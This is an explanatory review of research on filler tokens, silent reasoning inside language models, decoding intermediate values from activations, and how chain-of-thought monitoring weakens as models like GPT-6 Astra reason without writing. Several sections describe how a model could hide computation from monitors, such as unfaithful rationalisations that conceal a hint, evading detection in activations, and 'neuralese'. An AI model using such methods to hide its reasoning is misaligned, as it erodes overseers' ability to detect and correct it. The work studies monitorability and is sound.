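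The kind of filler mattered more in some models than in others. Nearly all 17 kinds helped Opus 4.5. With Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication most with no examples, such as random numbers and the digits of pi, tended to help most with ten. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy dropped from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at great length. A large drop like this is weak evidence about the model's ability to multiply.

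The researchers also gave Opus 4.5 a second task, which was to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, and its accuracy on the multiplications it answered stayed the same. The extra work was slight, since a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit. Filler made no significant difference with two harder conditions, which depended on remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

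### Where the ability comes from

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of Claude or Gemini, so they don't know whether those models learned from anything that resembled filler. The experiments show only that the models benefit from filler tokens without the experimenters training them to.

Training a model to use filler doesn't easily produce the same effect. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on examples with filler, and separately used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers after filler. Reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, such as colours and fruits on multiplication problems. Neither method gave the model an advantage from filler that persisted in later tests.

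OLMo 2's developers released copies of the model from many stages of training, which let Jang and colleagues track how the effect of filler tokens changed. They tested the 13-billion-parameter version on ARC with 64 line breaks before the answer. The line breaks lowered accuracy for most of the initial training on text and began to raise it slightly only near the end. During the later training to follow instructions, accuracy was about one point higher with the line breaks.

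## What do models compute while reading filler tokens?

Accuracy scores can show that filler helps a model, but not what the model computes at the filler positions. Outside researchers have only these scores for Claude and Gemini, because the companies don't release the weights. Brauer and colleagues therefore studied models with public weights, mainly DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They looked for intermediate results in the activations at the filler positions, then altered those activations to see whether the answer changed.

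### Four tasks with known intermediate steps

They chose tasks that require particular intermediate values, so they knew what to look for:

- One-fact addition: "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?" The model has to recall 14 and add 62.
- Two-fact addition: the question asks for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon. The model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them to get 80.
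- Letter position: the question asks for one letter of a name that the model has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. The capital is Chandigarh, so the answer is h.
- Systems of equations: the prompt defines several made-up variables, such as bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, then asks for 2cad − 29. The model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, and ignore the other variables.

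Each prompt told the model to answer immediately and included five solved examples that also contained filler. The table gives the best results with filler:

| Task | Model | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
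| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Systems of equations | Kimi K2 (easier version) | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Systems of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

The researchers tried several lengths and kinds of filler, so picking the best exaggerates the gains a little. But every length they tried gave a significant gain on the systems of equations. DeepSeek V3's gain on two-fact addition is small but probably real. With counting as the filler, 135 of the 1,500 questions went from wrong to right, and the reported p-value of about 5 in 10,000 implies that roughly 85 went from right to wrong.

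Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on one-fact addition, while scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved only from 43% to 47% on letter position and not at all on addition, so size alone isn't enough for a model to use filler.

Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so the researchers gave it an empty thinking section to stop it from reasoning in writing. In another experiment, they let it write the filler itself. It followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts; in most of the others, it skipped the dots and answered at once. In the attempts that followed the format, accuracy on systems of equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. Filler can therefore help even when the model writes it, although Kimi did so only because the prompt showed it how.

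### Why DeepSeek V3 gains on these tasks

DeepSeek V3 almost doubled its accuracy on the systems of equations but gained only one or two points on the mathematics sets in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, its gain from filler was not statistically significant. The difference seems to come mainly from the kind of task, since even on the four tasks here its gains ranged from three points to 30. Several features of a task probably matter, but nobody has tested which ones.

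The tasks differ in the number of steps they require. The systems of equations need only four small operations, while the generated arithmetic problems need five to seven, and many competition problems also require the model to find a method. Extra positions may help a model that can almost complete a calculation but may do little for one that is several steps short. Brauer and colleagues also made recall easy. For one-fact addition, they kept only facts that the model got right at least three times out of four when asked directly.

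Another is how much the model can do before the question ends. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* points out that models start working on a problem while they read it. Given a list of cities followed by a question about the country of the second one, a model has probably already looked up every country. Similarly, a model can evaluate an inner bracket in a nested expression as soon as it closes, which leaves less to compute during the filler. In a system of equations, the model doesn't know which variable it needs until the question at the end. It may have worked out cad = 79 by then, but it still has to find that value among the others, double it and subtract 29. Filler gives it more positions at which to do this.

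### From tungsten and carbon to 80

In the two-fact task, the prompt consists of the question, the label "Filler:", a row of dots and the label "Answer:". The measurements below come from many questions, and tungsten and carbon are only an example of the typical pattern.

The dots have to get information from the question, and the answer position has to get it from the dots. Brauer and colleagues measured attention on one-fact additions, where DeepSeek V3's answer position attended to the question most strongly at layer 40 of 61. Without filler, 15.8% of its attention at that layer went to the question. With filler, only 3% to 4% did, while 13% went to the filler when there were ten dots and 18% when there were 100. In the middle layers, the filler positions themselves gave 5% to 12% of their attention to the question, and later dots also attended to earlier ones. (Most of the answer position's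 attention, 70% to 90%, went to the instructions and solved examples with or without filler.)

The researchers describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer that replaces the direct connection. "Replaces" is too strong, because attention weights measure how much one position draws on another, not how useful the information is. The remaining 3% of attention could still carry everything the answer needs.

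To see what the positions contained, they used the logit lens to turn each activation into a ranking of tokens, and ignored every token that wasn't a number. For tungsten and carbon, they would check at each layer and position whether the top number was 74, 6 or 80. The next table gives the place where each value was easiest to read, across 244 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly after ten dots:

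| Value | In the example | Position | Layer | Top number in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 74 | The "Filler:" label | 50 | 78.7% of questions |
| Second atomic number | 6 | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The two atomic numbers are clearest at nearly the same depth but at different positions, as we would expect if the model recalls them in parallel. The sum is clearest eight layers later, at a position that can attend to both. The 74 is clearest at the label, before the dots begin, so the model can also use the label's position for computation.

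The figures for the 74 and the 6 are stronger evidence than the figure for the sum, because the model never writes those two numbers. The model answered these questions correctly, and layer 59 is almost the last, so the sum was bound to be near the top.

Without filler, the sum was still easy to read at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were weaker there and not clearly separated. The model has to handle both facts and the addition at the end of the prompt, instead of spreading them over a dozen positions.

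### When the answer is wrong

The same readings suggest where the calculation fails. With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 got 756 of 1,000 two-fact questions wrong. The researchers combined the readings from all the filler positions for each question and ranked the numbers:

| Among the two highest-ranked numbers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both atomic numbers | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| The sum | 21.7% | 2.0% |

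The model usually seems to have recalled 74 and 6 and then failed to add them. The figure for atomic numbers is higher in wrong answers, and Brauer and colleagues attribute this to the absence of the sum, which otherwise competes for one of the top two places. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. However, the measure counts only exact matches, so a model that added the numbers and got 81 would also count as having no sum.

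Recall fails more often on capitals. The city's name was one of the two top-ranked words from DeepSeek V3's activations in 58.3% of right answers and 47.9% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 57.5% and 41.6%. So some of these errors probably happen because the model doesn't recall the city, not because it picks the wrong letter.

### Moving activations from one question to another

A number can be readable at a dot without affecting the answer, so the researchers used activation patching to test whether the model relied on the number.

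Suppose the target question is the atomic number of tungsten plus 20, which is 94, and the donor question is the atomic number of carbon plus 20, which is 26. The researchers run the model on both, then replace the stored keys and values at the filler positions in the tungsten run with those from the same positions in the carbon run, at every layer. The prompt text, including "tungsten" and the filler dots, stays the same. If the answer depends on what the model computed at the dots, the replacement should make 26 more likely.

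Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer did typically rise, from 96th place among the model's possible next tokens to 11th. Ninety-sixth is already high in a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, because the model was already likely to produce a number. The model gave the donor's answer in only 13% of cases, or 22% when it had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong.

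The low rate of full swaps isn't surprising, because the answer position can still attend to the word "tungsten" and to everything the model computed while reading it. The question and the dots now support different answers, and the result usually reflects both.

This test also doesn't show that the model recalled the 6 at the dots. The dots in the carbon run might carry only the identity of the element, leaving the answer position to look up its atomic number, and the transplant would still favour 26. The systems of equations provide a better test because the prompt never states the middle value, such as cad = 79. In 409 pairs of questions with the same final calculation but different middle values, the transplant moved the donor's answer from 236th place to 15th. It changed the model's answer 34.7% of the time but produced the donor's answer only 6.4% of the time, so when it changed the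 answer, it usually disrupted the calculation instead of redirecting it.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the positions where a number is readable are the ones that matter. They used pairs of two-fact questions that shared one element and differed in the other, with 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions including the label. They replaced either all of these positions, only those where the logit lens often found the differing atomic number, or only the rest:

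| Number that differs | Positions replaced | Places the donor's answer rose | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The donor's answer started at about 90th place in both cases. Replacing the 12 positions where the first number is readable had almost the full effect, while replacing more than three times as many other positions had little effect. This is the best evidence that the logit lens finds information the model uses. It also shows that the dots aren't interchangeable, even though they look identical.

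These transplants don't measure how much of the accuracy gain depends on this computation, because wrong information at the dots might make a model answer incorrectly even if it could have answered correctly from the question alone. To measure this, researchers could stop the dots from attending to the question and see how much of the gain disappears.

### A different picture in Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention in this way in Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication. They blocked the filler tokens' attention to the whole prompt in some tests and only to the question in others. After ten solved examples, a row of random numbers raised accuracy from 63.9% to 67.0%, and accuracy was 67.5% with the question blocked. Without examples, counting raised accuracy from 42.1% to 50.4%, and blocking the question lowered it only to 49.5%. Most of the gain in these tests therefore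 can't come from working on the question at the filler positions.

The results were more suggestive when the researchers asked the model how many variables a short piece of code assigned. Filler made of animal names helped a lot on this task, while Fibonacci numbers helped only slightly. The researchers trained probes to predict the correct answer from the average activation over the filler. At layer 75 of 94, the probes were right 70.0% of the time with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, and 56.0% without filler, against 20% by chance. So more information about the answer builds up over some kinds of filler than others, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

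They also replaced the activations at the Fibonacci numbers with those from animal names, one layer at a time:

| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the accuracy difference recovered | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit emerges in early layers. The high figures there are weak evidence for this, because replacing the activations at layer 0 is nearly the same as giving the model animal names as input. The decline at later layers is more informative, because replacing the activations at layer 70 no longer helps. This suggests that the useful information has moved from the filler to the answer position by then, mostly between layers 30 and 70.

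Filler may work differently in different models. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 stored intermediate results at the filler positions, and filler placed before the question didn't help them. In Qwen3-235B, at least on multiplication, filler seems to help mostly by changing how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

### Reading the dots without knowing the question

The logit-lens readings for tungsten and carbon depend on knowing which numbers to look for, and someone checking a model for hidden reasoning might not know them. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) dealt with a simpler version of this problem. It applied the logit lens to a transformer trained on filler sequences and recovered the hidden characters from other tokens that the model ranked highly. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by contrast, had no special training to use filler.

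Brauer and colleagues built a decoding procedure that needs no labels and no training:

1. Record the residual stream at every layer and filler position. Each reading is a vector of about 7,000 numbers.
2. Apply the logit lens in the second half of the network, where it is more reliable. From each token's probability, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions. This removes tokens that are always likely there, such as the next dot.
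3. Add up the scores for each token over all these layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest.
4. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or concepts the first model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

One of the printed lists starts with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". "5", "Np" and "Californ" appear a little further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93. These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, which may be why "Californ" is on the list.

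The next table shows how often this procedure recovered the intermediate values when the model had answered correctly. Without a judge, a value counted as recovered if it was among the two highest-ranked numbers or words. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had two guesses. In two-fact addition, both numbers had to be right.

| Task | Model | No judge | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
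| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

When the judge got the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1%, so it wasn't just guessing common answers. But if a list contained "tungsten", the judge could still supply 74 from its own recall of the periodic table. The word might be there only because attention copied it from the question, before the model had recalled any number.

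Two further controls on two-fact addition address this. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the lists, the judge's accuracy fell to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% for Kimi K2, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, accuracy fell to 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge picks out numbers that are actually in the list and uses the words to identify the relevant ones.

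That is mostly right, but the judge still recovered both numbers in 39.2% of DeepSeek V3's cases after the researchers had replaced them with misleading ones, so it must sometimes have worked them out from the element names. The 82.3% is therefore a fair measure of what an informed reader could infer from the activations, but not of how often the model had computed both numbers. Still, both were among the ten highest-ranked numbers in 76.5% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers, so they were usually present even when they weren't at the top.

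The systems of equations avoid this problem because their variable names are nonsense and their numbers are random, so the judge had no context to use. It added almost nothing, yet the middle value was among the top two numbers in 82.1% of cases. When the middle value wasn't the top number, the top number usually came from another step in the same calculation.

### What the readings can miss

All four tasks have intermediate values that a number or a name can express. The logit lens translates activations into vocabulary tokens, so it can miss information that doesn't correspond to a token. For example, there may be no single word for a plan to mislead a user. Brauer and colleagues suggest that a capable judge might infer such a plan from related words, but they didn't test this. The lens also can't detect computation the model does through its attention patterns.

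These tasks also didn't reward the models for hiding their work. A model trained to avoid detection might spread a value over many directions in its activations, or make its activity look like ordinary processing of dots. The recovery rates don't measure how well the method would work on such a model. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on Claude, Gemini or GPT models.

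The researchers stored most of the models' weights with four bits each to fit the models on a few graphics processors. This reduces precision but doesn't seem to have created the pattern. When they repeated the two-fact analysis on DeepSeek V3's official eight-bit version, the first number and the sum were clearest at the same positions as before, and the second number was clearest four positions later than before. The rate of recovering both numbers without a judge fell from 34.0% to 28.6%, while the judge's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.6%.

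With the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation would typically affect later output, each of the three values was clearest at the same layer and position as with the logit lens, and the rates were within two percentage points. The findings are therefore less likely to depend on the choice of lens, although both lenses are limited to tokens from the vocabulary.

### One pass spread over many positions

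Filler might help a model carry out the steps it would otherwise write down, or it might help with the calculation the model already attempts when it answers immediately. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations, having it answer immediately, after 25 dots, or after written steps in a fixed format. They used 500 questions for each condition.

When the model answered immediately, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With filler dots, the values appeared at the same depths but over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. In the example with bec and cad, 158 would become readable just before the model wrote "158". The researchers conclude that computation over filler looks more like an ordinary single pass spread across the available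 positions than like a written derivation.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined how Claude Opus 4.5 evaluated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in an ordinary single pass. The value 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the network, 42 a little later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the values affected the calculation at those depths.

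The conclusion about filler is probably right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. A dot doesn't carry a result back to the bottom layer, so steps that depend on one another have to appear at increasing depths whatever method the model uses, and the order of the values couldn't have been very different. The researchers also compared averages by eye, on one task, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the two computations use different algorithms. An average over 500 questions can make a calculation look evenly spread across the dots even if the model uses only a few of them for each question.

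The computation could also be "spread out" in more than one way. In two-fact addition, the positions divide the work, with some holding the first number and others the second, and the transplants confirm that this division matters. In the systems of equations, many positions seem to hold the same series of values. The model might be repeating the whole calculation at these positions, then combining the results at the answer position to get a more reliable answer than any single attempt would give. Or it might have worked out cad = 79 while reading the definitions, so that at the dots it only retrieves that value and finishes the calculation. The readings fit this second explanation fairly well, since 79 was among the top five numbers in 95% of cases, the intermediate 100 in 42% and the given 50 in only 22%. But the early steps may be hard to find only because they happen in layers where the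 logit lens works badly.

Models can also do unrelated computation while writing ordinary text. In another experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens readings went from "arithmetic" in the lower layers to "nine", then "seven", and then the end of the word. The model had done a two-step calculation at a position where its output was about a painting. Without an instruction to concentrate on them, the target concepts almost never appeared.

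## When does a model still need to write its reasoning down?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do two easy steps of arithmetic while copying out an unrelated sentence. But if a chain of dependent steps is long enough, a model has to write down intermediate results, even with filler tokens.

This is the main argument against concluding from silent corrections and filler tokens that written reasoning is only for show. It applies to fewer tasks as models become able to do more without writing, and the amount they can do without writing has grown quickly.

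### Necessary and optional reasoning

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. It may be unable to do the task otherwise, which they call necessity, or it may be able to do the task silently but tend to write its reasoning anyway, which they call propensity. When a large model writes out the pen sum, the reason is probably propensity. It would need written reasoning to reconcile a year of the shop's accounts.

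A monitor can get useful information both from reasoning a model writes out of habit and from reasoning it needs to write to do the task. But training can change habits, for instance if developers reward shorter reasoning. Training is less likely to remove reasoning the model needs, because the model would fail at the task without it.

One model may need written reasoning for a task that another can do without it, so researchers have to test each model both ways. Llama 3.1 8B needed written reasoning for most GSM8K problems, while the model that Lanham and colleagues tested hardly needed it on ARC Easy. A fair test should also try filler or a repeated question in place of the reasoning, since a model that succeeds with a row of dots doesn't need the reasoning written out.

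Many of the best-known demonstrations of unfaithful reasoning used tasks that the model could do without writing its reasoning down. In a typical demonstration, the prompt contains a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C", and the model switches to C and writes a justification that never mentions the professor. The model can use the hint within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write the hint down.

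Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, call this use of text "CoT-as-rationalization" and contrast it with "CoT-as-computation". They repeated earlier experiments but made the unwanted behaviour hard enough that the models had to work through it in writing, which exposed it. METR's 2025 study, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, did something similar with hints and found that when using a hint took real work, the models' reasoning nearly always showed it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites METR's study among the evidence that CoT monitoring is highly informative in practice, but adds that nothing guarantees it will stay that way.

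Experiments with planted errors also suggest that a model's reliance on its written reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. In Jia and Mu's tests, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation in how often an edit spread to the answer, and the kind of edit accounted for 0.8%.

Even when a model must write down some of its reasoning to solve a task, it may leave out the part an overseer cares about, such as the patient's age in the diagnosis example. Korbak and colleagues likewise warn that the text for a hard task might contain only harmless-looking reasoning. They think many of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead, but a model with access to important systems might do damage in one easy step.

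### Informative without being faithful

Suppose the prompt hints at C, and the model's reasoning leads to D, followed by signs of doubt and an unexplained switch to C. This poorly explains why the model chose C, but a reader who sees the prompt can guess that the hint was responsible, which is enough for a monitor. METR found that reasoning that didn't acknowledge a hint often still contained enough evidence to tell that the model had used it.

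OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured this more broadly, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations changed the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few possible solution methods and checked whether the monitor could identify the one the model had used. A monitor that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than one that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. Monitorability varied, though, and was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can spot reasoning about pleasing the user.

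The researchers also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations. A small model reasoning at length could perform nearly as well as a large model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the small model this way takes more computing power and gives slightly worse results, a trade-off that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

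### How researchers measure unwritten reasoning

To know where the argument from necessity applies, researchers need to know how hard a problem a model can solve without writing. One measure is the no-CoT time horizon. It expresses the difficulty of a problem as the time a person would need for it, and finds the difficulty at which the model, answering immediately, succeeds half the time. (The model itself takes only a moment.)

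The method comes from METR's work on how long a task AI agents can complete. Each problem needs two pieces of data, the human time t and whether the model got the answer right. The researcher then fits a curve for the chance of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. Fitting finds the h and b that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. When t equals h, the formula gives a one-half probability of success. With a horizon of 3.5 minutes and b = 1, the model would solve a third of seven-minute problems and a fifth of 14-minute ones, so it can still solve some problems longer than its horizon.

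*Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (Greenblatt, December 2025) applied this method to competition mathematics. If stating the problem five times improved a model's score, Greenblatt used the better score. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of Anthropic's leading models had doubled roughly every nine months.

These estimates come from Opus 4.5 rather than from timing people. Greenblatt had the model, with reasoning on, estimate how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, would take on each problem. If the estimates are all too high or too low by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor, but the doubling time is still right. If the error is larger for hard problems than for easy ones, the doubling time is wrong too.

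Human time is also a poor guide to serial depth. A student might spend twenty minutes looking for a trick that a model recognises at once, leaving only a short calculation. Following 200 keys from locker to locker takes a person a few minutes, but it may need more dependent steps than the network has layers. A rising time horizon could therefore come from better recall and choice of method, even if the model can't follow longer chains unaided.

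### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the estimate in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate. It also had little time for testing and couldn't complete its planned tests of Astra as an agent.

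AISI returned to the subject in December. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the new report, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

| Model | Estimated no-CoT horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 minutes | Greenblatt, December 2025 |
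| Best earlier model in AISI's tests | About 6 minutes | AISI, December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 30 minutes | AISI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 40 minutes | AISI, December 2026 |

If Greenblatt's trend had continued, the best models would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026. Thirty minutes is about two doublings more, which the trend would have taken another year and a half to reach. This comparison is rough because Greenblatt and AISI may not have used comparable problems or human times, but AISI's own earlier results show a jump of similar size.

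Contamination could easily account for part of the jump, but it would have to be widespread to account for all of it. Suppose Astra's true horizon is six minutes and b is 1. It would then solve one in six of the 30-minute problems without memorised answers. To get half of them right, it would have to have memorised about 40% of the answers, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. With a steeper curve, the share would have to be higher. If AISI's set contains few problems as long as 30 or 40 minutes, the estimate also depends heavily on those few.

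OpenAI doesn't let the public run Astra with its reasoning switched off, so outside researchers can't repeat the test on problems written after the model was trained.

The December report covers more than mathematics. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

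### Better prediction, less need for text

One reason for the trend lies in pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict large amounts of text. The resulting network is the base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions and to reason. A standard measure of how well a base model predicts is perplexity. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it, then over N tokens

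perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that base-model perplexity is closely linked to unwritten reasoning. Models with lower perplexity can do more without a CoT, and some changes to the architecture also help models do more without one. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, LessWrong contributor draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading developers to publish figures for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

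Learning to predict text might teach a network to calculate silently, because the next word often depends on something the writer worked out but didn't write down. Suppose a training text reads, "The shop sold 17, 25 and 38 pens, 80 in all." Most writers don't show the addition. A network that can add the numbers internally will give "80" a higher probability, but it must finish adding them by the time it makes that prediction.

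This mechanism is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated. Models with lower perplexity are often also larger and deeper, and either of those could improve unwritten reasoning directly. Which explanation is right may not matter much for monitoring, though. If the ability comes with ordinary progress in pretraining, it will keep growing even if no developer tries to build a model that reasons without writing its reasoning down.

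Wang, Low and colleagues expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their CoT. They base this on two indirect measures, which they describe as imperfect. These are how well a model solves problems without CoT and how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning text should contain. Neither measures how often a model leaves out something important without being told to. For example, a model that can solve a problem without CoT may still write out every step.

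### What recurrent depth does to the limit

A change in architecture can raise the limit on unwritten steps more directly. In a model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, the software runs some of the layers several times before the model produces a token. Suppose an 80-layer network repeats its middle 40 layers r times. The longest chain of computation between the question and the next written token is then 40 + 40r layers:

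| Passes through the middle layers | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary transformer) | 80 |
| 2 | 120 |
| 3 | 160 |
| 10 | 440 |

In the locker problem, each extra pass would give the network more rounds of doubling. But if the number of passes is fixed, a long enough calculation still needs written steps. Looping a few times is much like adding layers, though looping many times could leave few practical tasks that need any text.

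Another design would remove the limit by feeding the model's final activations at one position back into the bottom layer at the next, instead of only the chosen word. Zhu and colleagues did this on a small scale when they replaced written totals with vectors. With this design, the chain grows with every position, as it does with written reasoning, but there is no text to read. AI researchers often call this "neuralese". In 2025, Korbak and colleagues named models that reason this way as a threat to monitoring.

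### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Greenblatt responded that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The reported amount of looping seemed limited, and Greenblatt expected Astra to still depend on written reasoning to some extent. Greenblatt was more worried that OpenAI or its competitors would keep increasing the looping until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, likewise said that a developer that has adopted the technique can increase the looping later.

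Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is no more than about twice as deep as in GPT-4. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, then described the architecture as less bad than he had assumed. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of this argument had signed the same warning a year earlier. Pachocki and Greenblatt both co-wrote the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results.

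The two sides agree that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI reports a decline even in tests that don't encourage the model to hide anything. Astra tends to write less, which gives a monitor less to examine. In some of the tests, though, its reasoning was still almost perfectly monitorable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) concedes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

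They disagree about the cause. OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to a more capable model, and says that the looping and any direct training on the content of the reasoning contributed little. Pachocki mentions better pretraining, which makes models smarter without written reasoning, and models' growing ability to manage their own reasoning. He adds that models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.

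Critics reply that the drop is too large for greater capability alone to explain. Earlier models had also become more capable, but their no-CoT horizons had risen much more slowly. Something else may have changed too. The looping could matter more than OpenAI thinks, training could have put indirect pressure on the reasoning, or the training data may have included many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models.

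The November study gives OpenAI's explanation some support, since it found the same general link between pretraining and no-CoT ability. But pretraining may not account for all of Astra's jump, and the study also found that architecture can make a difference. The best test would be to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model trained without looping. Only OpenAI could do that, and it would be very expensive, but comparing smaller versions of both models would provide some evidence.

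OpenAI's explanation is also the more worrying one. If written reasoning becomes less informative simply because models get better, every developer will face the same decline, whereas a company can undo an architectural choice or a training mistake.

### Training text and answer to agree

Developers may be able to counteract some of this by training models to write more informative reasoning. The obvious approach is to reward a model whenever a monitor reads its reasoning correctly, but earlier attempts brought only small and inconsistent gains. This approach also risks teaching the model to satisfy one particular monitor.

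*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that needs no monitor and rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. This raises I(O; Z | X), the information that the CoT Z gives about the output O beyond what the prompt X gives. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had shown that a monitor can't work if this quantity is zero. A positive value isn't enough, because the monitor also has to be able to extract the information.

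For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for an output o with its own reasoning z is

(1/|o|) × [ln P(o | x, z) − ln(average of P(o | x, z′) over all the sampled chains z′)]

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a model has to decide whether to give a customer a refund, and writes four chains of thought. One leads to the one-token output "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 after that chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If "yes" is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero, because the reasoning made no difference to the output.

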